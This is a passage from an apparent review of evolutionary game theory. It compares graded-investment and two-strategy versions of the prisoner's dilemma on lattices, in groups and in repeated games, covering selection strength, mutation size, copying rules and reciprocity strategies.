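With w = 100, investment persisted beyond the threshold. At r = 0.3, where the formula predicts that everyone ends up investing nothing, the lattice contained both high and low investors. The result didn't depend on how the players were arranged at the start.

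At r = 0.3 and moderate selection, invasion fitness is positive only for mutants who invest less than the residents, so only they can invade. Under strong selection, mutants who invest much more can invade too, but those who invest slightly more cannot. Investment can therefore rise only through mutations large enough to skip the levels just above the residents' own.

Continuing the count of neighbours shows roughly why. At r = 0.3, each unit a high investor invests lowers its payoff by 0.3 in each of four games, or 1.2 in total, so it needs more than 1.2 other high investors around it to beat a resident. A mutant that invests only slightly more than the residents has an average of one, which is too few. But if a mutant invests much more and selection is strong, a cluster that starts to win takes nearly every place that falls vacant beside it and fills its own gaps. In the limit of very strong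 selection, pair approximation gives a q of about one half for such a cluster, instead of one third. A high investor then has about 1.5 others around it, which is enough to beat a resident. Most lone high investors would still die out before founding such a cluster.

### Why small-step theory misses the split

The selection gradient depends only on mutants extremely close to the residents. At r = 0.3, those that invest less do better, so the theory predicts that investment will fall steadily to zero. This is correct for small steps, but it leaves out larger upward mutations that could spread. The simulations reached the high investment levels either through a rare large mutation or through several small ones in the same direction.

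The width of the gap depends on the selection strength, w. If birth rates rise exponentially with payoff and the functions are linear, the outcome of a contest depends on w multiplied by the difference in investment. Doubling w should therefore halve the gap, and Hauert's calculations show a narrower gap at w = 100 than at w = 50. For the same reason, small mutations do not always make selection weak. A typical step of 0.01 is small when investment ranges from 0 to 1, but with w = 100 the product is 1, which can be enough to affect birth rates considerably.

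Hauert and Doebeli tested the effect of mutation size in the continuous snowdrift game. They chose four sets of benefit and cost functions for which low investors prevail when everyone meets everyone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Selection was strong, and mutations with a standard deviation of 0.01 produced coexisting high and low investors in every case. They then reduced the standard deviation to 0.0001 and ran the simulations ten times as long, for 300,000 generations. In one case investment fell to zero, and in another it rose to the maximum, as small-step theory predicts. In the third, the whole population ended up on one side of the critical level or the other, depending on where it started. In the fourth, the population still split into high and low investors.

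The running example behaves like that fourth case. With four neighbours and w = 1, investment settled near 1.05 and everyone stayed close to that level. The invasion analysis shows that under strong selection, only mutants who invest more can invade a population at 1.05. Hauert calls this a degenerate form of branching, since in ordinary evolutionary branching mutants who invest less could invade too. In simulations, the population had already split at w = 10.

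Very small mutations don't prevent this kind of split because the selection gradient is zero at 1.05. Whether mutants spread there depends on the curvature of the invasion fitness, and strong selection changes that curvature. In the comparable snowdrift case, branching still occurred with mutations of about one millionth, although Hauert and Doebeli had to raise w to 800 and wait three million generations.

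In a two-strategy model, every player either cooperates or defects, so any lasting cooperation short of full cooperation has to be a mixture of the two types. Hauert and Doebeli's players could invest any amount, yet they still separated into two groups with different investment levels. This outcome is new for the dilemma, because two investment levels can never coexist in a well-mixed population.

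In the snowdrift game, small-step theory predicts branching for fewer benefit and cost functions on a lattice than in a well-mixed population, but simulations with strong selection produced diversity for many more of them. Hauert and Doebeli conclude that spatial structure tends to promote diversity overall.

### Investing in a group

Many kinds of help benefit several others at once. In the model of Luo and colleagues, each player and its k neighbours form a group of n = k + 1 members. A player belongs to its own group and to those of its neighbours, and makes the same investment in each. Every member of a group receives a benefit that depends on the group's total investment, including the member's own.

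With linear functions, a unit of investment costs c and produces a benefit b that the n members share equally. Pair approximation and death-birth updating give the condition

b/c > n²/(n + 2).

Investment rises to its maximum above this ratio and falls to zero below it. The two-strategy version of the group game has the same threshold, so graded investment again makes no difference when the functions are linear.

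For groups of five the threshold is 3.57. Luo and colleagues compare it with the threshold of 4 for pairwise games with four neighbours and conclude that cooperation emerges more easily in groups. The comparison depends on how one counts the benefit, because a group member gets part of its own investment back. At the threshold, an investment of 1 returns 0.71 to the investor and gives the other four members 2.86 between them. The others receive ten times the investor's net loss of 0.29, and by this measure the group game is more demanding than the pairwise one.

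A saturating benefit again produces a stable intermediate level. If a total investment of τ gives each member b(1 − e^(−βτ)), investment settles at

x* = [1/(βn)] ln[(n + 2)bβ/(nc)].

With b = 10, c = 1, β = 1 and groups of five, this is 0.53. In Luo and colleagues' simulations on a 100 × 100 lattice, where each player had four neighbours, investments gathered around the predicted level. Larger groups settle at lower investments.

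The network accounts for only a small part of this result. With these values, each member receives the full benefit function rather than a fifth of it, so an investor gets back many times its first units of investment. Investment would settle at 0.46 even in randomly formed groups, and the network raises this to 0.53. The group would do best at 0.78. A saturating group game of this kind is closer to the snowdrift game than to the Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma, so its stable level is weak evidence that neighbours can sustain investment that returns nothing to the investor.

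Luo and colleagues also studied benefits that stay small until the total investment approaches a threshold and then rise steeply. A low threshold leads to one stable level of investment. At intermediate thresholds there is also a critical starting level, below which investment falls to zero. Suppose groups have five members, the threshold is about 2.5, the steepness is 5 and b/c is 2. By their formula, populations that start above 0.40 settle at 0.60, and those that start lower fall to zero. At high thresholds the stable level is gone, and investment goes to zero or to the maximum. A two-strategy model of the group game can also have a critical point, but it is a share of cooperators rather than a size of contribution.

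Pair approximation does not always match simulation for group games. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) studied two-strategy games with several players. Its approximations matched simulations on cycles and on random networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, but differed systematically from simulations on other networks.

### The formula and best-neighbour copying disagree

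The formula gives a resting level of 0.36 for the eight neighbours of the 1999 simulation, and zero for twelve or more. With best-neighbour copying, however, Ifti and colleagues found average investments of 1.05 with eight neighbours and 0.6 with 80. For investment to stay above zero with 80 neighbours, the formula requires a marginal benefit more than 80 times the marginal cost, but in the running example the ratio is never higher than 11.4.

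Best-neighbour copying violates an assumption of Allen and colleagues' formula, so this result doesn't refute the formula. They assume that the probability of each event changes smoothly as payoffs change, which gives a mutant a smaller advantage or disadvantage the less it differs from the residents. With best-neighbour copying, a lead of 0.01 wins as surely as a lead of 10, so selection remains as strong as possible however small the mutations are.

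Hauert and Doebeli's simulations show that strong selection can sustain investment where the formula predicts none, but the effect they show is far too small to explain the whole discrepancy. In their example with r = 0.3, the benefit is 3.3 times the cost, and the formula requires 4 times. In the population with 80 neighbours, the ratio of benefit to cost is at most a seventh of what the formula requires.

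McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021) found that help that lowers the helper's own payoff can spread even when everyone competes with everyone for reproduction, once payoffs have a stronger effect on birth rates. This is another exception to a general conclusion from weak-selection theory, since models often suggest that such help can spread only if players compete with a few others nearby.

Overlapping neighbourhoods are probably also part of the explanation, since in simulations by Ifti and colleagues, cooperation survived with far more neighbours per individual on clustered networks than on random ones.

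But overlap alone cannot explain the difference. Allen and colleagues' value of σ for death-birth updating holds for any network that looks the same from every position, with or without triangles. A grid whose opposite edges join is such a network, so when mutations are small and copying is smooth, the threshold for eight neighbours is the same whether or not they are linked to each other. If overlap helps investors in the pairwise game on a grid, it must do so in combination with strong selection, perhaps because compact clusters contain sheltered players who score high enough to win every comparison they enter.

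The formula for four neighbours happens to give the same 1.05 as the 1999 simulation with eight, which makes the disagreement easy to overlook. Because the numbers of neighbours differ, this match confirms neither the formula nor the simulation. A more informative test would keep eight neighbours and the same functions while making copying gradually less random. If strong selection causes the disagreement, average investment should rise from near 0.36 towards 1.05.

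## Studies that compare graded and two-strategy versions

The 1992 and 1999 lattice studies differ in their payoffs and use of mutation as well as in the strategies they allow, so comparing them cannot show how much graded choice contributes by itself.

The effect of graded choice is also hard to isolate in studies of other games. Earlier simulations with discrete strategies and strong selection had suggested that a lattice protects cooperators who reward each other from defectors who reward each other. In *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations*, dos Santos and Peña (2017) assumed graded probabilities and weak selection instead, and found that spatial structure can work against the rewarding cooperators. Because they changed both assumptions at once, we cannot tell whether graded choice reversed the result.

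A few studies change only the available strategies and keep the population, the copying rule, and the payoffs for full cooperation and full defection the same. Most of them use the interpolation formula to set the payoffs for cooperation levels between 0 and 1. *Towards a rigorous framework for studying 2 player continuous games* warns that extending a two-choice game to a continuum can lead researchers to misclassify the game, so the payoffs each study used matter.

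### Discrete, continuous and mixed strategies

Zhong, Kokubo and Tanimoto reported in the journal *BioSystems* that graded and two-strategy games can have drastically different outcomes on networks. An overlapping group, Kokubo, Tanimoto and Hagishima, in *A study on how Continuous and Mixed strategies differently enhance network reciprocity*, then examined why. They compared three kinds of strategy:

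- With a discrete strategy, a player always cooperates or always defects.
- With a continuous strategy, a player has a level s between 0 and 1 and receives the interpolated payoff.
- With a mixed strategy, a player cooperates fully with probability s and otherwise defects, and its payoff depends on what the players actually did.

Theory predicts the same equilibrium for the graded and two-strategy versions in a well-mixed population, where everyone interacts with everyone. *Evolutionary dynamics and stability in discrete and continuous games* (Day and Taylor, 2003) shows that the usual stability conditions for discrete games are a special case of those for continuous games. *Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space* finds that everyone ends up defecting in both versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Mutation only spreads the population into a narrow peak,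 whose width grows with the cube root of the mutation strength.

Kokubo and colleagues simulated 4,900 players on one of four networks: a lattice, two kinds of small-world network (mostly local links plus some shortcuts), and a scale-free network, where a few players have very many links. Players had 8 or 12 neighbours on average and copied the most successful of them. The simulations started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, or with cooperation levels spread evenly from 0 to 1.

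They set R = 1 and P = 0, varied what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator (T − R) and against a defector (P − S), and ran each of 121 combinations 100 times. When both gains equal r, the game is a donation game with a cost of r and a benefit of 1 + r. The table shows their results for three families of games on every network except the scale-free one. Its second column, calculated from the payoffs, shows how the ratio of added benefit to added cost changes as everyone cooperates more.

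| Defecting gains something against | Benefit-to-cost ratio as cooperation rises | Continuous compared with discrete | Mixed strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators and defectors equally | Constant | As much cooperation or more | More than continuous |
| Cooperators only | Falls | More cooperation | More than discrete |
| Defectors only | Rises | About the same | Far more than either |

In the last family, the continuous and mixed versions gave similar results on scale-free networks, both slightly higher than those of the discrete version. Kokubo and colleagues attribute the wide variation between runs there to the levels that the best-connected players happened to start with.

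The second family shows the clearest effect of graded choice. On the lattice with eight neighbours, cooperation in the two-strategy population collapsed to zero once T passed a threshold. The continuous population kept some cooperation beyond that point, and its most common level of cooperation fell gradually as T rose.

The payoffs suggest why. If T = 1.2 and S = P = 0, a player at level x whose partner is at level y receives y(1.2 − 0.2x). When everyone cooperates fully, a small increase in a player's cooperation raises the partner's payoff by five times as much as it lowers the player's own. When everyone is at 0.4, the ratio is 14, because a player gives up less by cooperating when the partner cooperates less. Cooperation can therefore fail at high levels and still be worthwhile at lower ones, as in the running example.

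Kokubo, Wang and Tanimoto (2015), in *Spatial reciprocity for discrete, continuous and mixed strategy setups*, likewise found that the differences depend on the type of dilemma. They contrasted games bordering the snowdrift game with games bordering the stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator.

### The effect of luck

Mixed strategies often produced the most cooperation because of chance. With discrete or continuous strategies, the less cooperative of two players always earns more from their encounter, but with mixed strategies the more cooperative player can earn more if it happens to defect while its partner cooperates. Kokubo and colleagues argue that these lucky wins help more clusters of cooperators survive the early spread of defection.

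Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, found a similar effect with a different copying rule. Each player compared its total payoff with that of one random neighbour and usually copied the neighbour if it had scored higher. In some simulations, half the players on the lattice had a fixed level of 0.9 and never copied anyone. At costs where cooperation could otherwise survive, these fixed players reduced cooperation among the others in the discrete and continuous versions but raised it in the mixed version. In the mixed version, a fixed player that defected by chance could outscore a full defector, and anyone who copied it would then cooperate 90 per cent of the time.

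Random variation can also remove the benefit of a lattice. According to EvoLudo's page on mixed strategies, this happens if reproductive success depends on a single encounter: the spatial pattern is destroyed, and the results match those of a well-mixed population. The continuous version avoids this complication, so it is better suited to studying graded investment.

### When more levels make no difference

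When benefits and costs are linear, adding investment levels does not seem to change the threshold for cooperation. In Si and colleagues' donation game on a lattice with eight neighbours and no fixed players, cooperation survived in both the discrete and continuous versions up to about r = 0.13, where the benefit is about 8.7 times the cost.

Jiménez, Lugo and San Miguel (2009), in *Resistance to learning and the evolution of Cooperation*, studied the investment game on a 100 × 100 lattice. Players could invest between 0 and 1, and each had four neighbours and copied the most successful one. When the cost and benefit functions were linear and initial investments were random, average investment dropped abruptly where the benefit was four times the cost. Hauert's simulations of the two-strategy game, with the same copying rule and number of neighbours, had a similar threshold. The two games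 also share a threshold under death-birth updating with weak selection.

Kokubo and colleagues sometimes found more cooperation with continuous strategies in the donation game, but they averaged the results over eleven widely spaced values of r, so the averages do not show whether the threshold moved.

A population given intermediate levels of cooperation can still end up with only full defection and full cooperation. Szolnoki and Chen (2019), in *Gradual learning supports cooperation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, added 20 levels between these two. Players were placed on a square lattice with four neighbours each, and the payoffs were T > 1, R = 1 and S = P = 0. Each player compared its score with that of one random neighbour and, if the neighbour had scored higher, copied its level with high probability.

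At T = 1.02, all the intermediate levels died out. Full cooperators and full defectors coexisted, with about 40 per cent cooperators, as in the two-strategy game. Above T = 1.038, cooperators died out in both versions.

This conflicts with Kokubo and colleagues, who found that intermediate levels survived in their second family, which has the same payoffs. The copying rules probably explain much of the difference. At T = 1.02, a player surrounded by full cooperators gains only about 0.004 by moving down one level. With Szolnoki and Chen's noise setting of 0.1, that lead makes copying only 51 per cent likely, so selection between adjacent levels is very weak. With best-neighbour copying, the same lead would always determine which level is copied.

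The number of levels probably matters less. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026) considers players who take part in two networks and have a level of cooperation in each. It derives a condition for selection to favour one of n strategies, then makes the grid of strategies ever finer. The sums become integrals and the coefficients are only rescaled for the number of strategies, so the discrete condition turns smoothly into the continuous one.

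### Growth from almost nothing requires a curved benefit

Jiménez and colleagues also repeated the 1999 experiment, starting with very low investments and allowing occasional mutations. Investment rose to a substantial level only if the benefit saturated and the cost was low. With a linear benefit, average investment stayed near its starting value even when the cost was low.

By their definition, a cost is low if the marginal cost of the first unit is less than a quarter of the marginal benefit at the maximum investment. The running example barely qualifies when investments are capped at 1, since its marginal cost is 0.70 and the limit is 0.74.

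Their explanation is that a saturating benefit makes a small extra investment most valuable to neighbours when everyone invests little. The straight-edge condition does not predict that cooperation fails to begin with linear functions, because under it, high investors advance at every level if the cost is low. Graded levels and small mutations are therefore not always enough for cooperation to begin, because the shape of the benefit function also matters.

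### Copying part of the way

With graded levels, players can also move towards a successful neighbour's level of cooperation without matching it. Szolnoki and Chen tested this by letting players move only one level towards a neighbour each time they copy it. With 20 intermediate levels, a full cooperator that copies a defector gives up only about 5 per cent of its cooperation, rather than all of it as in the two-strategy game.

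At T = 1.2, far above the two-strategy threshold of 1.038, the whole population settled at a single cooperation level of about 0.4. It did so whether the simulation began with every level or with only full cooperators and full defectors. More cooperation survived as the number of intermediate levels increased.

The effect was similar on random networks and strongest on scale-free ones. Szolnoki and Chen divided each player's payoff by its number of neighbours so that well-connected players did not gain an automatic advantage. On scale-free networks, cooperators in the two-strategy game then died out at temptations (T) of 1.1 and above. With three intermediate levels and one-step copying, cooperation survived at every temptation tested, up to T = 2.

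To find the mechanism, Szolnoki and Chen measured how fast the border moved between a region of full cooperators and one of full defectors. One-step copying slowed whichever side was winning, but it slowed defectors more. Defectors normally spread quickly, while cooperators must first build a compact front, so defectors may lose more of their advantage when copying is slower.

The measurements only partly support this explanation because they come from two different games. Szolnoki and Chen measured the advance of defectors at T = 1.1 and that of cooperators at T = 0.9. At T = 0.9, defecting against a cooperator no longer gives a higher payoff than cooperating, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

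They also tried exaggerated copying, in which a player moves one level beyond the player it copies. Players soon reached the two extremes, and the outcome was the same as in the two-strategy game. The benefit to cooperation therefore came from moving by small steps.

Jiménez and colleagues had already found a similar benefit in the investment game. In their model, a player who invests x and whose best neighbour invests y changes its investment to

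αx + (1 − α)y,

where α measures resistance to learning. If α is 0.5, for example, a player who invests 0.2 and follows a neighbour who invests 0.8 moves to 0.5. This resistance raised average investment when costs were too high for exact copying to sustain much cooperation. It also widened the range of costs at which mutants with higher investments could invade a selfish population.

Part-way copying creates new levels between existing ones, but without mutation it cannot take players above the highest level already present. When Szolnoki and Chen started with only two adjacent middle levels, one-step copying never produced any others. Part-way copying can therefore help sustain cooperation, but a uniformly selfish population needs mutation to start cooperating.

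### How far a mutation can jump

Moving from a two-strategy game to a graded one usually changes both the available investment levels and how much a single mutation can change investment, although a graded game could also allow mutations from one extreme to the other. Kokubo and colleagues varied the available levels without relying on mutation, so their results don't show the effect of mutation size.

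In a well-mixed population playing a single round, the size of mutations affects only how fast investment declines. If a mutant is equally likely to invest any amount from 0 to 1, the mutants that replace the residents invest half as much as the residents on average. Ten replacements would reduce an initial investment of 1 to about a thousandth on average. If each mutation changed investment by at most 0.01, the same decline would take at least a hundred replacements.

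Mutation can matter more if it favours one direction. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) shows that when mutations are rare, a strategy's long-run share depends on how often mutation produces it and on how likely each mutant is to take over. Suppose the investments in the running example can only be 0 or 1, with 100 players, a selection strength of 0.01 and birth rates that rise exponentially with payoff. A mutant who invests 1 takes over 0.67 per cent of the time, and a mutant who invests 0 takes over 1.42 per cent of the time. If upward mutations were more than 2.1 times as common as downward ones, the population would spend most of its time investing 1.

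García and Traulsen compared two versions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma that used the same set of strategies but allowed different mutations. Each of the eight strategies specified a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection. In the first version, any strategy could mutate into any other. In the second, a mutation could change only one of the three instructions, and this restriction substantially reduced cooperation.

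Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, differs from constant defection in two instructions. Unrestricted mutation can turn a defector into tit-for-tat in one step, but if each mutation changes only one instruction, the population may first have to pass through a strategy that defects once and then copies its partner. Among defectors, this intermediate strategy earns the same payoff as they do, so it can spread only by chance.

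*A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* (LaPorte and Nowak, 2023) compares small and large jumps for graded strategies. In its repeated donation game, a player cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects. LaPorte and Nowak prove that the payoffs are the same if players instead give a graded amount of help that depends linearly on what their partner last gave.

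With small mutations, p and q both rise if p − q exceeds the cost-to-benefit ratio, and both fall if it does not. A population therefore cannot cross between these two regions through small mutations, but it can when mutants are drawn from all possible strategies.

Suppose the cost is a quarter of the benefit and everyone cooperates 10 per cent of the time, whatever their partner did. A mutant that cooperates with probability p = 0.8 after its partner cooperates and q = 0.01 after its partner defects earns slightly more against these residents than they earn against each other, because it seldom helps a partner who defects. If it takes over, p − q is 0.79 and more cooperative mutants can invade.

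For strategies with p greater than q, LaPorte and Nowak prove that cooperation prevails on average if the benefit is more than 2 + √2 (about 3.4) times the cost. With small mutations, the outcome would depend on where the population started.

Stewart and Plotkin (2015), in *The Evolvability of Cooperation under Local and Non-Local Mutations*, studied repeated games where players respond to both players' previous moves. They found that small mutations made mutual cooperation harder to reach, but it lasted much longer once it had evolved.

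These results do not transfer directly to the single-round game on a lattice. In the repeated game, a large mutation can change how a player responds to its partners, whereas in the Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma it changes only how much the player gives to everyone. Under best-neighbour copying, a small increase in investment can survive inside a cluster where a large one would fail. But in Hauert and Doebeli's simulations with strong selection, some increases could spread only if they were large. EvoLudo's mixed-strategy simulator offers both small mutations and mutations to any level, so researchers could easily compare the two on a lattice.

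### Differences between the two games

In this table, "shown" means that the difference appears under more than one copying rule, and "absent" means that both games behave alike.

| Feature | Difference | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome when everyone meets everyone | Absent | Cooperation disappears in both games |
| Where cooperation can start | Dependent on the rule | Under best-neighbour copying, tiny investments can grow if the benefit saturates. Under death-birth updating, a single mutant can succeed in either game |
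| Resting level | Shown | Investment can settle partway if the benefit-to-cost ratio falls as investment rises. With two strategies, the researcher fixes the amount given |
| Threshold with linear functions and exact copying | Absent | The required ratio is about the same in both games |
| Threshold with part-way copying | Dependent on the rule | Small steps towards a model let cooperation survive at higher costs or temptations |
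| Coexistence of types | Dependent on the rule | Strong selection can split graded investors into two groups, while one-step copying leaves a single level |
| Sensitivity to mutation size | Dependent on the rule | Mutation size hardly affected average investment under best-neighbour copying, but often changed the outcome under strong selection with noisy competition |

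## Theory of graded investment when partners meet repeatedly

On a lattice, investors do well because their neighbours tend to invest too. Repeated meetings can support investment even in a well-mixed population, because a player who gives more in one round may receive more from the same partner in the next. The evolving trait is then a rule for responding to a partner, and the two players' rules together determine how much they invest.

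In the two-strategy game, a tit-for-tat player answers a defection with a defection. Graded investment makes cheating harder to deal with, because a partner can give slightly less than it receives. Suppose two players in the running example invest 1 in every round, and one of them cuts its investment to 0.95. It saves 0.035 per round and its partner loses 0.15. If the partner retaliates only when the other player invests nothing, the cheat keeps its gain. If the partner copies the cut exactly, the cheat gains 0.035 once and loses 0.116 in every later round. Ending all investment in response would also deter the cheat, but it would end a good relationship over a trivial mistake.

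### Raising the stakes

In 1998 Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt proposed a strategy for partners who start as strangers. A raise-the-stakes player opens with a small investment, then compares its own last investment with its partner's:

- If the partner gave the same, the player raises its investment by one step.
- If the partner gave more, the player raises its investment by two steps.
- If the partner gave less, the player drops to the partner's level.

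If the opening offer and the step are both 0.1, two raise-the-stakes players invest 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. Against a partner who never invests, a raise-the-stakes player loses only the opening offer, which is a loss of 0.07 in the running example, while a player who opened at the efficient level of 2.44 would lose 1.71. The two-strategy game doesn't allow such a cautious opening. Roberts and Sherratt concluded that raise-the-stakes can readily invade a population of non-altruists and that no strategy can exploit it effectively.

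However, the rule doesn't specify when players should stop raising their investments. In the running example, the pair passes the efficient level in round 25, and from round 115 each player's costs exceed its benefits. A ceiling on investment would prevent this, but the rule would have to include a suitable one from the start. With linear benefits and costs, overshooting is not a problem because the pair gains from every increase.

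Killingback and Doebeli raised a more basic objection in 1999. When offers can vary continuously, a mutant whose opening offer and steps are arbitrarily close to the residents' can still produce completely different play. Suppose two players move at the same time and raise their offers in steps of 0.1, but one opens at 0.10 and the other at 0.09. In round 2, the player who opened at 0.10 drops to 0.09, while the other rises two steps to 0.29. They then swap these two offers every round and never go higher.

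In a population where few opening offers are identical, most pairs would get stuck in this way. A player with a step of 0.05 would alternate between 0.09 and 0.19 instead of 0.09 and 0.29, while its partner would give as much as before. Selection would therefore favour ever smaller steps, until players hardly moved beyond their small opening offers. Killingback and Doebeli concluded that raise-the-stakes evolves into defection. If players can choose only among a few set amounts, exact matches are common and the problem disappears.

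### Responding to the partner's last offer

Wahl and Nowak (1999), in *The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied rules that respond smoothly, so that a tiny shortfall has only a tiny effect. Their linear reactive strategies have three parameters: an opening offer, an intercept d and a slope λ. After its partner has given y, a player gives

d + λy,

within limits of 0 and 1. The slope measures the player's responsiveness, or how much more it gives for each extra unit it receives. Benefits and costs are straight lines, with a benefit of b and a cost of c per unit.

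Wahl and Nowak found that the cooperative strategies able to resist defectors are optimistic, generous, and uncompromising. They open with a high offer, give more than the partner last gave, and give the maximum only if the partner did.

The rule 0.2 + 0.8y, with an opening offer of 1, has all three. A player using it offers 0.6 after its partner offers 0.5, and 1 after its partner offers 1. With b = 3 and c = 1, two players who use this rule each earn 2 per round. A defector paired with such a player soon receives only 0.2 per round, a benefit of 0.6, so it does much worse than two players who both use the rule.

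More generally, an uncompromising rule has d = 1 − λ, so it gives a defector 1 − λ per round. In a long relationship, the defector earns less than a pair of cooperators if λ is greater than c/b. For example, when b is three times c, a player can give a defector up to two thirds of the maximum before defecting earns more than cooperating.

By LaPorte and Nowak's equivalence, the same limit applies to two-strategy players who cooperate with certain probabilities, so it does not depend on grading.

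Generosity also lets players recover from mistakes. If two players copy each other and one accidentally gives 0.5 instead of 1, they take turns making the low offer forever. With the rule 0.2 + 0.8y, the shortfall shrinks by a fifth each time a player responds to it.

There is a limit to how much error cooperation can withstand. Wahl and Nowak found that cooperation can emerge only if

b(1 − p) > c,

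where p is the probability of a mistake. At b = 3c, the error rate must be below two thirds, and at b = 1.25c it must be below one fifth. The condition is necessary but doesn't guarantee cooperation.

Cooperation didn't last in this model either. More cooperative strategies generally invaded the ones that could resist defectors, and defectors eventually invaded the more cooperative strategies. In the long run, the population either cycled endlessly or settled into a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors.

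### Responding to one's own payoff

A player may not be able to observe how much its partner invested. In 2002 Killingback and Doebeli proposed a rule that requires only the player's own payoff. After a round in which it earned P, the player invests

a + bP.

Here b is the weight a player gives to its payoff, not a benefit. Generous partners raise P and so receive more in the next round. But a player's own investment lowers P, so a player that gives a lot in one round gives less in the next, even if its partner did nothing to deserve this.

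Killingback and Doebeli derived a threshold for cooperation to start growing from nothing:

b > C′(0) / [B′(0)² − C′(0)²].

If the marginal benefit of the first unit is B′(0) = 5 and its marginal cost is C′(0) = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1/(25 − 0.01), or about 0.004. Such a weak response is enough because a small extra investment raises the partner's payoff by five times the amount invested. A partner with a weight of 0.004 then gives back about 2 per cent of the extra investment. That return is worth five times its size to the first player, or 10 per cent of the extra investment, which just covers the cost. In the running example, where the marginal benefit starts at 8 and the marginal cost at 0.7, the threshold is 0.011.

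In simulations of ten-round games, average investment rose from 0.01 to a substantial level. Near the threshold, ten rounds are enough for the formula to be a good guide, because each response is only about 2 per cent of the change that caused it and the chain of responses dies out almost immediately.

The threshold predicts when investment will begin to rise, but not the level at which it will stop. André and Day (2007) obtained the same threshold in *Perfect reciprocity is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma*, using a more general model that also covers higher investments.

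### A stable level for every degree of responsiveness

André and Day assumed that two players interact for so long that their investments settle down, and that the rounds before this hardly affect their average payoffs. They call the point where investments settle a stable agreement. For example, two players with the rule 0.2 + 0.5y settle at 0.4, because the rule responds to an offer of 0.4 with 0.4. The response rule can have any shape, but only the level of the agreement and the slope of the rule at that point matter. This slope is again the responsiveness λ.

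Suppose all residents invest I and a mutant settles at slightly more, I + δ. A resident partner responds by giving λδ more. The mutant therefore gains λB′(I)δ and pays C′(I)δ, so giving more is worthwhile if λB′(I) exceeds C′(I), and giving less is worthwhile if it does not. Neither is worthwhile when

λB′(I) = C′(I).

Allen and colleagues' equation for a network has the same form, with 1/k in place of λ, where k is the number of neighbours. In the running example, a responsiveness of one quarter therefore supports the same investment as death-birth updating with four neighbours.

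| Responsiveness λ | Investment at which neither giving more nor giving less pays | Share of efficient payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0875 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.05 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.74 | 96% |
| 0.75 | 2.15 | 99% |
| 1 | 2.44 | 100% |

A population can obtain most of the possible gain even if its players are only moderately responsive. Unlike the number of neighbours in a network, which is fixed, responsiveness is part of the strategy and can evolve. The condition therefore permits outcomes ranging from players who ignore each other and give nothing to players who match each other exactly and give the efficient amount. André and Day think this is why earlier studies had not found a single stable strategy.

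### How perfect reciprocity gains an advantage

To choose among these outcomes, André and Day considered what happens when mutants meet each other. The usual analysis ignores these meetings because they are rare when mutants are rare. Here they can be decisive because mutants lose so little against residents, with a loss proportional to δ², while the gain from meeting another mutant is proportional to δ.

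Suppose residents in the running example have a responsiveness of 0.25 and invest 1.05. A mutant with a responsiveness of 0.5 invests 0.01 more than a resident when the two meet, and earns about 0.000009 less than a resident earns with another resident. When two mutants meet, each responds to the other's higher investment. They settle at an investment 0.0175 above the residents', and each earns 0.036 more than a resident does with another resident. Residents also gain from meeting mutants, but less. The mutants therefore have the advantage once they make up more than about one in 1,200 of the population. If they deviated less from the residents, the required share would be even smaller.

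The same argument works against every stable level except the one at λ = 1. There, more responsive mutants no longer gain this advantage over residents, and the condition λB′(I) = C′(I) becomes B′(I) = C′(I), which holds at the efficient level. André and Day also found that in a finite population, perfect reciprocity is the only kind of rule against which no mutant with a slightly different investment is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant.

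The simplest such rule is the mirror rule, under which a player opens with the efficient investment and then copies whatever its partner last gave. Once investments stop changing, the partner gives as much as it receives, so it cannot exploit the mirror player for long. In the running example, a defector gains 7.30 from a mirror player in the first round and nothing afterwards, while two mirror players earn 5.59 each in every round, so the defector is behind after two rounds.

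The proof assumes that relationships are long and that players respond in the same way throughout, which rules out a player who copies its partner until shortly before the end and then stops giving. André and Day expect that cooperation would be less feasible, or even impossible, without the second assumption. They point out that many interactions are too brief for partners to reach a stable agreement, and consider this a more serious problem than the rarer cases in which investments would never settle.

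The simulations offer weaker support than the proof. They used B(u) = 2u and C(u) = u², and two populations that started with a responsiveness of −1 both reached 1 within 2,000 mutations. However, one mutation in a hundred produced a perfect reciprocator in a single step, so about 20 would have appeared in that time.

André and Day introduced them deliberately because random changes almost never produce one. A linear rule with a slope of 0.99 leads to an investment of 1.0 if its intercept is 0.010, but 1.2 if its intercept is 0.012. Mutants with slopes close to 1 therefore nearly always settle at the wrong level. In their view, this explains why Wahl and Nowak's simulations showed only a tendency towards high responsiveness. They argue that copying a partner is biologically simple and should arise more often in nature than in a simulation with random slopes and intercepts. This is plausible,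 but their prediction then depends on how mutation works as well as on selection.

Payoff-based rules cannot reach perfect reciprocity. At the efficient level of investment, marginal benefit equals marginal cost. If a partner gives one unit more, a payoff-based player raises its investment, but the extra cost lowers its own payoff and so reduces the response. In the running example, its responsiveness at the efficient level is 0.7b/(1 + 0.7b), which is below 1 for any positive weight b. André and Day conclude that some mutant can always invade such a population. Killingback and Doebeli's simulations don't contradict this, since investment can remain above zero in a changing mixture of rules. The simulations suggest a lasting mixture, but André and Day note that very slow change would look similar.

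### Does a cooperative population stay cooperative?

Le and Boyd reached a less favourable conclusion in *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2007). They analysed a limited set of strategies with cooperation levels from zero to one. A generous strategy earned the highest possible payoff against its own type and was stable near the cooperative equilibrium. But uncooperative strategies could always invade at the equilibrium point, so cooperation could eventually break down.

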